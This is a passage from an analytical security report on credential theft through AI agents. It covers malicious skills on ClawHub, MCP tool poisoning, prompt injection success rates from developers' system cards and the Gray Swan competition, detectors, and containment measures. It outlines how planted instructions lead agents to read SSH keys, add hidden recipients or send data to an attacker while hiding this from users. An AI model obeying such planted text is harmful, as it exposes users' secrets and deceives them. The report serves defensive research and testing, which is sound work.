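Products offered for sale may not work. Proofpoint doubts that an agent would process the hidden text in one of the PDF samples, and it calls the methods experimental. It had not seen criminals use them regularly or at large scale, and it speculates that criminals have little reason to switch while deceiving people remains effective. Press coverage in August 2026, including *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) and a Cybersecurity Dive article, drew on Proofpoint's findings,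 so it is not separate evidence.

Proofpoint also mentions one real-world case, which Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42 found earlier in 2026. A scam page contained instructions meant to make an AI ad-review system approve the page. The goal was to get past a filter, not to obtain a credential.

None of these reports confirms that a web page, email or service record led an agent to give a criminal a working credential. Such a theft would be easy to miss. If a browser agent copied a password from a private repository, the site's records would show the owner's account opening a file from the owner's computer. An investigator would need the agent's tool-call log to discover that an attacker's page had led it there, and a user who didn't suspect the agent would have little reason to check that log.

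## Malicious skills and tool descriptions

Users choose which skills and outside tools to add to an agent, unlike the web pages and emails it comes across while it works. Skills and tools can both bring in text written by a stranger, which the harness presents to the model as guidance. A skill can also include programs that steal files without any help from the model.

### How skills and tool descriptions enter the context

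A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, contains a name, a short description and instructions in ordinary prose. The folder may also contain scripts. Users find skills in online registries, many of which check very little. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied two large registries that mainly list skills from public GitHub repositories, and neither vetted them. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw, accepted uploads from anyone whose GitHub account was at least a week old, according to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy.

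An installed skill loads in three stages, as Guo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MalSkillBench*, explain:

1. When a session starts, the harness puts the skill's name and description into the context.
2. When the user's request matches the description, the agent loads the full instructions.
3. The agent runs any scripts that the instructions call for.

Many harnesses run these scripts on the user's own computer with the user's permissions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, point out that a skill doesn't need separate approval to access each credential. A skill that fetches weather forecasts can therefore read the same cloud keys as one that manages servers.

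*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) explains why many defences against prompt injection don't work against malicious skills. These defences assume that instructions come from the user and that outside text is only data. But a skill consists of instructions from a third party, so a hostile instruction sits among many legitimate ones and gains the same authority, much as it would in an instruction file.

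The supplier of tools connected through the Model Context Protocol provides a program called a server, which sends the harness a list of its tools. Each entry has a name, a description and the arguments (input values) that the tool accepts. The harness puts the list into the context, and the model uses it to determine when and how to call each tool. When the model calls one, the harness sends the arguments to the server. A hostile supplier can therefore plant an instruction in a description to pass a secret as an argument, and receive the secret without a separate return channel.

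### Written instructions and bundled scripts

Some malicious skills work entirely through written instructions to the agent. Liu and colleagues describe an email skill that instructed the agent to add the attacker as a hidden recipient of messages without telling the user. If one of those messages contains a password, the attack meets all three conditions for credential theft through a manipulated model, because the model itself sends the password to the attacker.

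Other skills include a script that steals the credentials. One skill on ClawHub offered weather forecasts. Its script fetched them, but according to Antiy it also sent the attacker a file containing OpenClaw's keys for paid AI services. The model did not read or send the keys itself. It ran a program that the user's request seemed to need, and the program would have stolen the same keys if the user had started it by hand. The case therefore does not meet the second condition, and the skill is ordinary malware distributed as a skill.

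The boundary is not always this clear, because a skill's instructions usually lead the model to start the script. Khan's route into Cline also ended with code that the model never read, but there the planted text made Claude install a package unrelated to its task of sorting issues. A useful test is whether ignoring every planted instruction would have prevented the theft. Doing so would have protected users of the email skill but not users of the weather skill.

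### ClawHavoc

The largest documented campaign involving skills relied mostly on a third method, a false setup step. The first malicious skill in Antiy's timeline appeared on ClawHub on 27 January 2026. On 31 January, seven accounts published 386 more, 354 of them from a single account. The security company Koi disclosed the campaign the next day and named it ClawHavoc.

The skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, office integrations and video summarisers. Their documentation often ran to 500–700 lines and included a prerequisites section listing a required helper program, which was malware. On Macs it was Atomic macOS Stealer, a known program that shows a fake password window and then collects browser passwords, session cookies, SSH keys, cryptocurrency wallets and Telegram sessions. Someone who controls OpenClaw through Telegram could therefore lose control of the agent too, as in Okta's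 main test.

Whether these skills manipulated a model depends on whether the user or the agent followed the setup step. Paul McCarty, who also analysed the Nx malware, told The Hacker News (2026) that the skills convinced users to run malicious commands. Antiy also says the skills tricked people, although it chose its name for the malware partly because a skill can manipulate OpenClaw too. Guo and colleagues describe the same kind of setup step as an instruction to the agent, which treats it as guidance and installs the program.

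Both descriptions can be right, because a person and an agent may read the same file. If the user copied the command into a terminal, the theft does not meet the second condition. If the agent ran the installer or talked the user into running it, the theft meets all three once the stolen passwords reach the attacker. None of these accounts includes figures for how often each happened, so the number of malicious skills is weak evidence of how many agents the attackers deceived.

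#### How researchers counted the packages

Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub and judged 341, about 12%, malicious, according to SC Media. *Hundreds of Malicious Skills Found in OpenClaw’s ClawHub* (Underhill, 2026) quotes Koi's researchers as saying that 335 of the 341 seemed to come from one campaign. Unit 42 cites a higher estimate from Bitdefender, which found malicious code in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed in the platform's first weeks.

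Antiy counted many more malicious skills, 1,184, by 5 February. It searched ClawHub's historical repository, which includes skills already removed from the marketplace, whereas Koi counted only those available at one moment. The 3,498 skills Antiy found on ClawHub were what remained after the large-scale removals, so dividing 1,184 by 3,498 doesn't give a meaningful infection rate. Antiy's timeline includes only 390 malicious skills up to 31 January, so the other 794 must have appeared in the next few days or be missing from the timeline.

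Two of the 12 accounts behind the 1,184 packages uploaded 1,067 of them, or 90%. An attacker can easily upload another copy under a new name, so the total is a poor measure of the number of attackers or victims. Download counts are somewhat more informative. Sixty packages from one account were still available when Antiy published its report, and they had 14,285 downloads. Some of those downloads may have come from researchers or automated copying, and a user who downloaded a skill may never have installed the helper.

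ClawHub removed most of the malicious skills and added a reporting system that hides a skill once three users report it. Antiy considers these measures necessary but far from sufficient, and also wants automated analysis and a dedicated response team. Reporting works only after someone notices a problem, and users are unlikely to notice a program that copies passwords in the background.

### Tool poisoning

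Almost a year before ClawHavoc, Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025) showed that a tool's description alone could lead to credential theft. Invariant, which sells security software for agents, named the attack tool poisoning. Its researchers built a server with a tool for adding two numbers and connected it to Cursor. The tool's description included instructions to read two files before using the tool and to put their contents into an extra argument. The files were the user's SSH private key and a list of the user's connected servers, often with their credentials.

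When the user asked for a sum, the agent read both files and sent them to the researchers' server. Cursor asked the user to confirm the tool call, but even the expanded view did not show the key among the arguments. The attack meets all three conditions, and it needed no malicious code on the user's computer. Invariant doesn't say how many attempts it made, so we can't tell from this demonstration how reliable the attack is.

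In a second experiment, the researchers connected Cursor to a trusted email server and their malicious one. This time, the adding tool's description contained a false rule about how to send email. The agent then sent every message to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient. The agent never had to call the malicious tool, because the harness puts the descriptions of all connected tools into the same context. A log of tool calls would have shown only calls to the trusted server, with the attacker's address among the arguments.

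A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it. A trusted project folder poses the same problem because its files can change later, but a tool description changes on the supplier's side.

Invariant recommends that clients, the programs that connect agents to servers, show users the full descriptions and place stricter limits on data passing between servers. It also recommends pinning, in which the client stores a hash, a short fingerprint of the approved description, and checks it before each use. If *d*₀ is the approved description, *d*ₜ the current one and *h* the hash function, the client should permit the tool only if

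*h*(*d*ₜ) = *h*(*d*₀).

Pinning a tool's description prevents later changes, but it doesn't protect against a description that was malicious from the start or against instructions planted in the results a tool returns. Showing users the full description would help only those who read it. One tool's description can also affect how the agent uses another supplier's tool.

One client, Codex, has since fixed a related flaw that let a project change its settings after approval. That flaw involved files in the project folder, whereas a poisoned tool description comes from the server. Invariant's first experiment also depended on a confirmation window that hid part of the data, which a client can fix without changing the model.

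Invariant blames the protocol for trusting tool descriptions too much. Willison, commenting in the same month, put more of the blame on the models, which he said will trust any text that sounds convincing. The experiments support Invariant's view at least as well, because a model has to rely on descriptions to use tools and the protocol gives it no way to tell which parts are unreliable.

### What the marketplace studies measured

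Four studies from 2026 give a broader picture of malicious skills, but they chose their samples in different ways and counted different things:

| Study | Sample | How the researchers confirmed malicious skills | Malicious skills | Result for credentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills from two registries, January 2026 | Ran suspicious skills with fake keys; two reviewers had to agree | 157 | 107 skills (68%) tried to get at credentials |
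| Chen and colleagues | Random sample of 17,022 from the 170,226 skills on SkillsMP, February 2026 | Ran suspicious skills in Claude Code with fake keys; three reviewers | 83 | 28 of 337 issues (8.3%) classed as credential compromise |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 skills from three marketplaces, 2026 | Two reviewers read skills that a detector had flagged | 131, of which 82 were disguised | 35 of the 82 disguised skills (43%) aimed mainly at secrets |
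| Guo and colleagues | 703 malicious skills from ClawHub, found by starting from public reports | Two reviewers | 703 | 33 skills (4.7%) classed as credential theft |

The first three studies suggest that malicious skills are rare in large registries. Liu and colleagues found that 0.16% of skills were malicious, Chen and colleagues found 0.49%, and Etteib and colleagues found about 0.10%. Koi found a much higher share, 12%, on ClawHub during an active campaign. The 703 skills in MalSkillBench can't be used to estimate how common malicious skills are, because the researchers deliberately collected known malicious ones.

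All these shares are probably too low. Liu and colleagues ran each suspicious skill for at most 60 seconds, which would miss an attack that waits longer. When they reviewed 413 of the 4,130 suspicious skills they had not confirmed, they classed 1.9% as missed attacks. If that sample is representative, the test missed roughly 80 attacks in total. Another 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that had not fired during the test, and it is unclear how many would have done harm.

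Etteib and colleagues saved time by having software choose which parts of a skill to examine. It divides the skill into passages, such as paragraphs and blocks of code, and gives the whole text to a small language model. The software then measures attention, the weight that the model places on each token as it processes the text. If *A*ᵢ is the average attention that token *i* receives, a passage *s* gets the score

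score(*s*) = Σ *A*ᵢ, summed over all tokens *i* in *s*.

A more capable model then checks the five highest-scoring passages for malicious instructions. The method assumes that a planted instruction can work only if the target model attends to it.

This method caught 11 of 21 malicious skills in a laboratory test, so the marketplace scan probably missed many. The scan also read only text and did not focus on attacks in scripts. The two human reviewers could not settle 121 of the 359 flagged skills, and the reported precision of 83% excludes those.

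#### A few publishers dominate the samples

One publisher produced 85 of the 157 malicious skills in Liu and colleagues' sample. These 85 imitated well-known brands, carried an assurance that users' credentials would never leave the computer, and included a step that downloaded and ran the attacker's code. In MalSkillBench, two accounts produced 569 of the 703 skills, and 607 of them used a false prerequisite like those in ClawHavoc. Percentages from either sample therefore mostly describe a few templates that attackers copied many times.

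This affects one of Liu and colleagues' main conclusions, that attackers fall into two types, data thieves and those who take control of the agent. Of the 118 skills that downloaded and ran outside code, eight (7%) also tried to override the agent's instructions, compared with 16 of the other 39 (41%). But about 83 of the 118 came from the one large publisher. If none of that publisher's skills tried to override instructions, excluding them would change the rates to roughly 23% and 43%. The two types may still exist, but the evidence for them is much weaker than it appears in the full sample.

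Liu and colleagues also report that 84.2% of the 632 security problems they labelled were in SKILL.md files rather than in scripts. Only 33.1% belonged to the categories for attacks that manipulate a model through instructions. Many of the others were ordinary download commands in the documentation, which a person or an agent could run.

A few skills did attack the agent in ways that conventional malware does not. Liu and colleagues found one that sent all of the agent's requests to Claude through the attacker's server. Forever Security's researchers used the same return channel in their test of Claude Code. Guo and colleagues put 12 of their 703 skills (1.7%) in categories that target the agent's goals, identity or instructions. They give the example of a skill that changed Claude Code's settings so that every new session fetched and ran the attacker's code, even if the user never used the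 skill again.

#### Honest skills that expose keys

Chen and colleagues found exposed credentials in 520 skills, mostly because of developers' carelessness rather than malice. In 352 of them, the code printed sensitive values while it ran, often because a developer had forgotten to remove testing code. This might do little harm if only the developer saw the output, but the harness also adds it to the agent's context, where an attacker can exploit it through a planted instruction.

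Chen and colleagues also tested whether outside text could cause a secret to be exposed. They planted a request for the key in content that a skill would normally process, such as a web page. The fake key appeared in at least one of three attempts for 237 skills that had seldom or never exposed it in ordinary use. They counted any exposure, including in the agent's own output, so the key did not necessarily reach an attacker. Even so, removing every malicious skill from a marketplace would leave many that make a later prompt injection more damaging.

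### Why 8.3% and 43% do not conflict

Chen and colleagues' 8.3% is a share of issues, while Etteib and colleagues' 43% is a share of skills. A made-up example shows how large a difference this can make. Suppose that there are ten malicious skills with five issues each, and four of the skills exist to steal keys. Each of those four has one issue that reads the keys and four that hide the code or download other programs. Credential theft then accounts for

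4 / 50 = 8% of issues, but 4 / 10 = 40% of skills.

Chen and colleagues' own data show the same effect. Their 28 credential issues occurred in 16 of the 83 malicious skills, or 19%.

The rest of the gap comes from definitions and samples. Chen and colleagues labelled each technique separately. Over half of the issues they found fell under remote exploitation, which covers code that lets an attacker run further programs. One skill in their study downloaded a program that then collected passwords, so a skill can steal credentials through an issue with a different label. Etteib and colleagues classified each skill by its main goal. Their 43% covers only disguised skills, leaving out 49 whose malicious purpose was obvious.

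The choice of detector also affected the result. Credential theft was the main goal of about 46% of the disguised skills found by the attention-based method, but only about 35% of those found when the same judge read every skill in full, because the full reading missed more of the thefts buried in long documentation.

Liu and colleagues' 68% is higher because it includes every malicious skill with a step that tries to access credentials, whatever the skill's main goal. MalSkillBench's 4.7% is low because it leaves out some skills that lead to credential theft. Guo and colleagues classed skills with a false prerequisite as malware delivery, although the malware in ClawHavoc stole passwords and keys. The 68% is the most relevant of these figures for a user deciding whether to replace their credentials after installing a malicious skill, but it may still miss thefts by programs that the skill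 downloads later.

### Screening a marketplace

A marketplace could scan skills before listing them, but measured detection rates depend heavily on which skills researchers use to test the scanners. Guo and colleagues added 3,214 generated malicious skills to their collection to cover more kinds of attack. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus programs, detected 87.9% of the 703 skills from ClawHub but only 21.6% of the whole collection. It was good at recognising the malware in the dominant campaigns but caught only three of the 33 skills classed as credential theft.

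The best scanner in the comparison, a tool from Sentry that uses a language model, caught 98.4% of the malicious skills. It also flagged 937 of 4,000 popular skills that the researchers treated as harmless, or 23.4%. Suppose that a marketplace uses this scanner and that 0.5% of its skills are malicious, about the share that Chen and colleagues found. The probability that a flagged skill is malicious is then

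(0.005 × 0.984) / (0.005 × 0.984 + 0.995 × 0.234) ≈ 2%.

Reviewers would have to examine nearly 50 flagged skills to find one that was malicious. The true number may be lower, since popular skills may resemble malicious ones more than average skills do. A large marketplace would still need many reviewers or have to reject many legitimate skills. Relaxing the scanner would reduce false alarms but let more malicious skills through.

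## How well models resist planted instructions

A marketplace can scan skills before anyone installs them, but nobody can check every email, web page and pull request before an agent reads it, so some planted instructions will reach the model. Whether a theft follows depends partly on how often the model obeys them. AI developers now publish attack success rates, mostly in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. For models released in 2026, the published rates range from zero to above 40%, and much of that variation comes from differences in what the testers counted.

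### What an attack success rate counts

In a test of Claude Opus 5 that Anthropic reported in July 2026, an automated attacker called Shade, made by the security company Gray Swan, had 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended thinking (the model reasons at length before it acts) and no added safeguards, about 45 of the 8,000 attempts succeeded, or 0.56%. But a persistent attacker would have got through in 13 of the 40 scenarios, or about a third. The share of successful attempts is the better guide to the danger from one planted email, while the share of scenarios matters more when an attacker can keep trying against the same target, for example by opening one issue after another.

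A rate also means little without the number of attempts behind it. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, strong attacks in a Gray Swan test got through to that model 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance, 100 attempts would succeed with probability

1 − (1 − 0.047)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%.

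The lower observed figure suggests fixed differences between scenarios, like those between computers with open and closed return channels in the earlier made-up example.

Testers can use fixed or adaptive attacks. A fixed test replays a stored set of attacks, which makes models easy to compare, but the set becomes less useful over time. Anthropic has retired one fixed benchmark, ART, because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes the earlier Gray Swan competition that ART grew out of. An adaptive attacker watches how the model responds and revises the attack. On a newer fixed benchmark, attacks on Claude Mythos 5 succeeded within 15 attempts only 2.6% of the time. When professional testers used adaptive attacks against it in a browser, 29.7% of single attempts succeeded. The scenarios also differed,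 so adaptation doesn't explain the whole gap.

Attacks called "adaptive" are also not always adapted to the model being tested. In the coding test, Shade had refined its attacks against earlier models before Anthropic ran it on the newest ones. Some of Opus 5's improvement over its predecessor may therefore be due to the attacks being better suited to other models.

Finally, an attack can be counted as a success even if no secret leaves its owner's control. *CodeIPI*, the UK AI Security Institute's test for coding agents, uses fake secrets in a container with no outside network connection, so it can record attempted thefts but not completed ones. Simulated environments can also miss attacks that work on real systems, as GitInject showed. None of the rates below is a rate of credential theft, and most mix data theft with other harmful actions, such as deleting files or making payments.

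### The public competition

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public set of results, from a three-week competition that Gray Swan ran with a $40,000 prize fund. The 464 participants attacked 13 anonymised models in 41 scenarios covering tool use, coding and control of a graphical interface. In each scenario, the participant could write text in one place that an outsider might plausibly control, such as an email or a code comment. The agent then had one turn, with as many tool calls as it needed, to finish the user's task.

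To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent take a specified harmful action and hide this from the user in its final reply. Software checked the agent's tool calls for the action, and a language model judged whether the reply hid it. After removing duplicates, the organisers counted 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts, or 3.2%. Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, at 0.5%. The rate was 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 1.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 4.8% for Kimi K2. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 8.5%. In the main rounds, at least one attack worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in each of the 37 scenarios, and against Opus 4.5 in 13 of them.

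These rates are too low for credential theft because they count an attack as successful only if it stays hidden, and the attacker still has a stolen key if the agent mentions the theft afterwards. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action, hidden or not, in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, and the more robust models did so in 1–3%. The rates are also lower because they include attempts that participants chose not to submit for judging. Of the 67,634 attempts submitted, 12.8% succeeded.

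An expert who reuses a successful attack template could do much better than the average rates that Dziemian and colleagues report. They consider these rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks because participants saw the conversation so far and knew exactly which action to aim for. The bound accounts for that extra information but not for differences in skill, since the rates average over all participants. A few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results, and one participant's template worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes.

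The organisers then reran 2,679 successful attacks against every model. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Opus 4.5, 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 53% on Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model. The 44 attacks in the set that had originally succeeded against Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL worked on Opus 4.5. Criminals therefore have a reason to practise on the most resistant model they can buy. The results also show that a fixed benchmark made up mostly of attacks on weak models will make a strong model look safer than it is.

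### Developers' figures from late 2026

Gray Swan has repeated the competition with new scenarios, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now test their models on attacks from the later rounds. These are the estimated chances that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds:

| Model | Anthropic's test, July 2026 (1,130 attacks) | OpenAI's test, September 2026 (1,810 attacks) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | – |
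| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | 27.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% | – |

The second column comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Only GPT-5.6 Sol appears in both tests, and its two results differ by seven points, so Astra's 8.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 5's 2.0%. OpenAI's set includes attacks from an additional round. OpenAI also tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested its own models without them.

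Anthropic's tests with Shade and with professional testers give a less tidy ranking. Each cell shows the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios with at least one success. All the models used extended thinking and had no added safeguards:

| Model | Coding, 200 attempts per scenario | Computer use, 200 attempts per scenario | Browser, 10 attempts per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
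| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 31.5%; 81 of 129 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%; 7 of 40 | 2.25%; 4 of 14 | 0.93%; 9 of 129 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%; 8 of 40 | 0.82%; 4 of 14 | 29.7%; 71 of 129 |

Of the four Claude models, Sonnet 5 had the highest attack success rate on the fixed benchmark but the lowest in the browser, where Mythos 5 did almost as badly as Opus 4.8. The benchmark would have misled a company choosing a model for a browser agent. Progress over time is easier to see. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that attackers given 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 in a test with a graphical interface. By July, the corresponding figure for Opus 5 was one scenario in 14, or 7%, though the attacks may have changed.

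OpenAI reports a larger improvement in its own tests. Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect injections, up from 96.23%, so the attack success rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, a factor of about 18. On Gray Swan's attacks, Astra's rate was about a third of Sol's. Part of the difference arises because the two tests use different units. Another likely reason is that OpenAI's test uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker from the same programme that helped train the model.

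In a separate OpenAI test that used ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions instead of planted text, Astra disclosed data it should have protected in 4.5% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 8.8%. OpenAI designed these tasks to be difficult, so the rates don't predict how often the models leak data in everyday use. But they show that a model can resist nearly all injections in one test and still send data to the wrong place in another.

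### Zero successes in 720 attempts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test that Anthropic commissioned from an outside company, Trajectory Labs. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 attack scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and ran each one ten times. In auto mode, where a classifier checks the agent's actions before they run, Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each resisted all 720 attacks. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, running in Codex with its comparable auto-review mode, 5.83% of attacks succeeded, although OpenAI released a newer version of that mode before Anthropic published the figures.

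The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers a browser test from Anthropic's system card in which no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 scenarios when auto mode was on.

In the Trajectory Labs test, with permission checks switched off and no added safeguards, the average attack success rate across the three Claude models was 0.09%, which matches two successes in 2,160 attempts. Auto mode therefore had almost no successful attacks left to prevent, so the test is better evidence that the models themselves resisted these particular attacks than that auto mode is effective.

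Zero observed successes don't imply a true rate of zero. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the 95% upper bound on the true rate *p* is the value at which such a run of failures would still have a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

For *n* = 720, this gives a bound of about 0.4%. But the ten runs of each scenario used the same situation and may nearly always have the same outcome. If so, they count as one observation, *n* is 72, and the bound rises to about 4%.

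The right value probably lies between these. If ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same scenario, the effective number of independent attempts is roughly

720 / (1 + 9ρ),

which is 720 when ρ = 0 and 72 when ρ = 1. With ρ = 0.5 it is about 131, and the bound is about 2.3%. The GitInject results suggest a high correlation, since every attack there either worked in all five runs or failed in all five. The competition suggests a lower one, because attacks that had once beaten a Claude or GPT model sometimes failed when the organisers repeated them.

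These bounds don't apply to attacks unlike the ones in the test. The calculation treats the 72 scenarios as a random sample of the attacks an agent will meet, but Trajectory Labs chose them and refined the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. A real attacker would look for attacks the sample left out and could test each idea on Opus 5. Willison (2026) later relayed security researcher Johann Rehberger's claim that an attack outside the test set had succeeded against auto mode 80% of the time. Adding more scenarios of the same kind would have lowered the calculated bound without making such an attack less likely to work.

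The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a more demanding test that Gray Swan is running, a three-week public bounty for indirect injections against complete agent products, including the harness. Reflection, Beam's developer, is co-funding it with other AI companies.

### Training against injection

Developers make models more resistant to planted instructions mainly through adversarial training. An automated attacker plants instructions, and training rewards the model for completing the user's task without obeying them. The attacker can then look for instructions that still work. OpenAI uses GPT-Red for this and had already given the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas a model trained this way in December 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Steps Up Security as ChatGPT Atlas Faces Ongoing Prompt Injection Threats* (2025).

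The reward for finishing the task is important because, without it, a model could learn to resist every injection by ignoring all outside text, which would make it useless for reading email. Training must teach the model to use the facts in a message without following the instructions in it.

This training seems to matter more than general ability. In the competition, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had similar scores on a difficult science test, yet attacks on Gemini succeeded at almost twice the rate. Across all 13 models, the correlation between science scores and attack success was weak (−0.31) and not statistically significant. But participants also successfully attacked SecAlign 70B, a Meta model trained specifically to resist injections. Its failures became more frequent after several thousand attempts, possibly because participants had found a method that worked and kept using it.

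### Detectors and the attackers who adapt to them

A detector is a separate check that screens text or actions for signs of an attack. Anthropic uses probes to inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and its auto mode adds a classifier that checks outgoing actions. Meta offers a comparable pair of tools for its open models. VentureBeat reports that the pair reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft combines a detector with "spotlighting", which sets untrusted text apart from the rest of the prompt.

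Detectors stop many attempts but are less effective against an attacker who keeps trying. When Anthropic turned on probes for Opus 4.8 without extended thinking in the coding test, the share of attempts that succeeded fell by about three-quarters, from 17.44% to 4.11%. The number of scenarios in which Shade succeeded at least once fell by only about a third, from 38 of 40 to 26 of 40.

Anthropic argues that an attack must defeat the probes and the classifier independently, because the probes examine incoming text and the classifier examines outgoing actions. For example, if each layer missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get past both if the layers' mistakes were unrelated, but 10% would if the same attacks fooled both. AI Now's disguised checking tool, which agents ran in auto mode, suggests that some attacks fool both.

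The classifier's misses are easier to see in tests where the model doesn't refuse the attack first. Apollo Research, a British AI-safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic cautions that the attacks were designed to find failures, so these are not the miss rates in ordinary use.

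Published defences have a poor record against attackers who adapt. According to Dziemian and colleagues, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr et al., 2025) found that adaptive attacks easily got past defences whose developers had reported attack success rates of 0%. Anthropic cites the same paper when it warns that fixed tests can give a false sense of security. Developers have to release a detector before they know what attackers will try, and attackers can then revise their text until it passes. Meta's 1.75% comes from AgentDojo, a fixed public test, so it doesn't show how well Meta's tools would perform against an attacker who adapts.

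### Whether to rely on the model

There is a good case for giving the model much of the responsibility. Its resistance applies to every tool and return channel, including ones the harness's developers overlooked. It can also stop data-flow attacks, which a harness can't prevent by withholding tools. The usual alternative, asking a person for permission, works badly. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary permission prompts. They rejected it 13.6% of the time, and only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than real developers, but the gap between them and auto mode is very large.

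Even a low attack success rate can matter in a widely used product. Anthropic wrote that a rate of about 1% against a browser agent in its tests "still represents meaningful risk". An attacker can also repeat an attack wherever it works, so one discovery may affect everyone who uses the same model. The published rates also depend heavily on where the planted text appears. Forever Security's planted instruction files worked in over 90% of tests on Codex and about half of those on Claude Code, far above the rates in the system cards. OpenAI has acknowledged that prompt injection may never be fully solved, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that it "may never be totally mitigated", as Dataconomy reported.

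How much to rely on the model therefore depends on the attacker and the key. Current models will probably ignore most of the crude instructions that researchers have found on public websites, and that may be enough protection for an agent holding a low-value, short-lived key. A publishing token for a widely used package is valuable enough to justify weeks of an attacker's work, and none of the tests so far measures how well a model would resist that much effort.

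## Limiting what a deceived agent can read and send

If weeks of work might defeat a model, the owner of a valuable key has to plan for the model being deceived. Several defences still help at that point, because they limit what the agent can read, where it can send data, or what a thief can do with a stolen key. They act at different points in an attack:

| Defence | What it blocks | Main cost |
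|---|---|---|
| Separate jobs for untrusted text and for secrets | The attacker's text reaching an agent that holds a secret | The jobs can exchange only narrow, checked results |
| Tracking or separating untrusted data within the agent | Tool calls by a redirected model | More time and computing; some ordinary tasks fail |
| Isolation of files and processes | Reading secrets elsewhere on the computer | The agent can't use the owner's other files and programs |
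| Credential broker | Reading the key that the agent works with | Setup for each service |
| Restricted network destinations | Sending data to the attacker's server | The agent can't reach sites that are not on the list |
| Human approval | Any step that the prompt shows clearly | Interruptions; unattended jobs have to wait |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | No step, but they limit the damage after a theft | Tasks stop at the limits; more keys to manage |

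### Narrow and short-lived credentials

Help Net Security's *Bots exploited leaked AWS key from Docker image in under 8 seconds* (2026) describes how Billy Tsouvalas and Nick Nikiforakis of Stony Brook University measured what thieves do with exposed keys. Over four months, they published 300 Docker images (packaged copies of software), each containing decoy keys for OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The study did not involve agents, but someone who steals a key from an agent can use it in the same ways.

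In the first round of 100 images, the median time before somebody tried an AWS key was 51 seconds, and bots had tried all of them within 15 minutes. Suppose that a thief takes a one-hour token at a random moment in its life and uses it 51 seconds later. The chance that it has expired by then is only

51 / 3,600 ≈ 1.4%.

Short-lived credentials do little against an automated thief who uses them at once, but they help much more against one who waits. The OpenAI keys saw small bursts of use after each upload and then nothing for several weeks. About a month after the last upload, one key received 143 requests in under 24 hours, which emptied the account. A key that lasted one day would have expired by then. The researchers speculate that thieves check keys, resell them and leave them idle until a buyer uses them.

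Narrow permissions also helped. Some of the OpenAI and Anthropic keys in the second round had restricted permissions, and nobody used them to run up model charges. The bots apparently checked permissions first. They were looking for computing credit, though, and a read-only GitHub token might be enough for a thief who wanted source code.

Limiting an agent's access is difficult because the owner has to predict what the agent will need. If a coding agent's token doesn't let it open a pull request, the agent will finish its work and then fail to deliver it. Short-lived tokens also require a service that issues new ones, and the credentials used to request them must be kept secret too. In RyotaK's attack on the Claude Code action, two values in the job's environment were enough to obtain a token much more powerful than the job's own.

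### Isolating the agent and restricting its connections

Docker Sandboxes, a product for running coding agents, puts each agent in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own operating-system kernel. The agent can do anything inside the microVM, including installing software with administrator rights. According to Docker, the agent can't reach the owner's other files or processes except through connections that the product shares by design.

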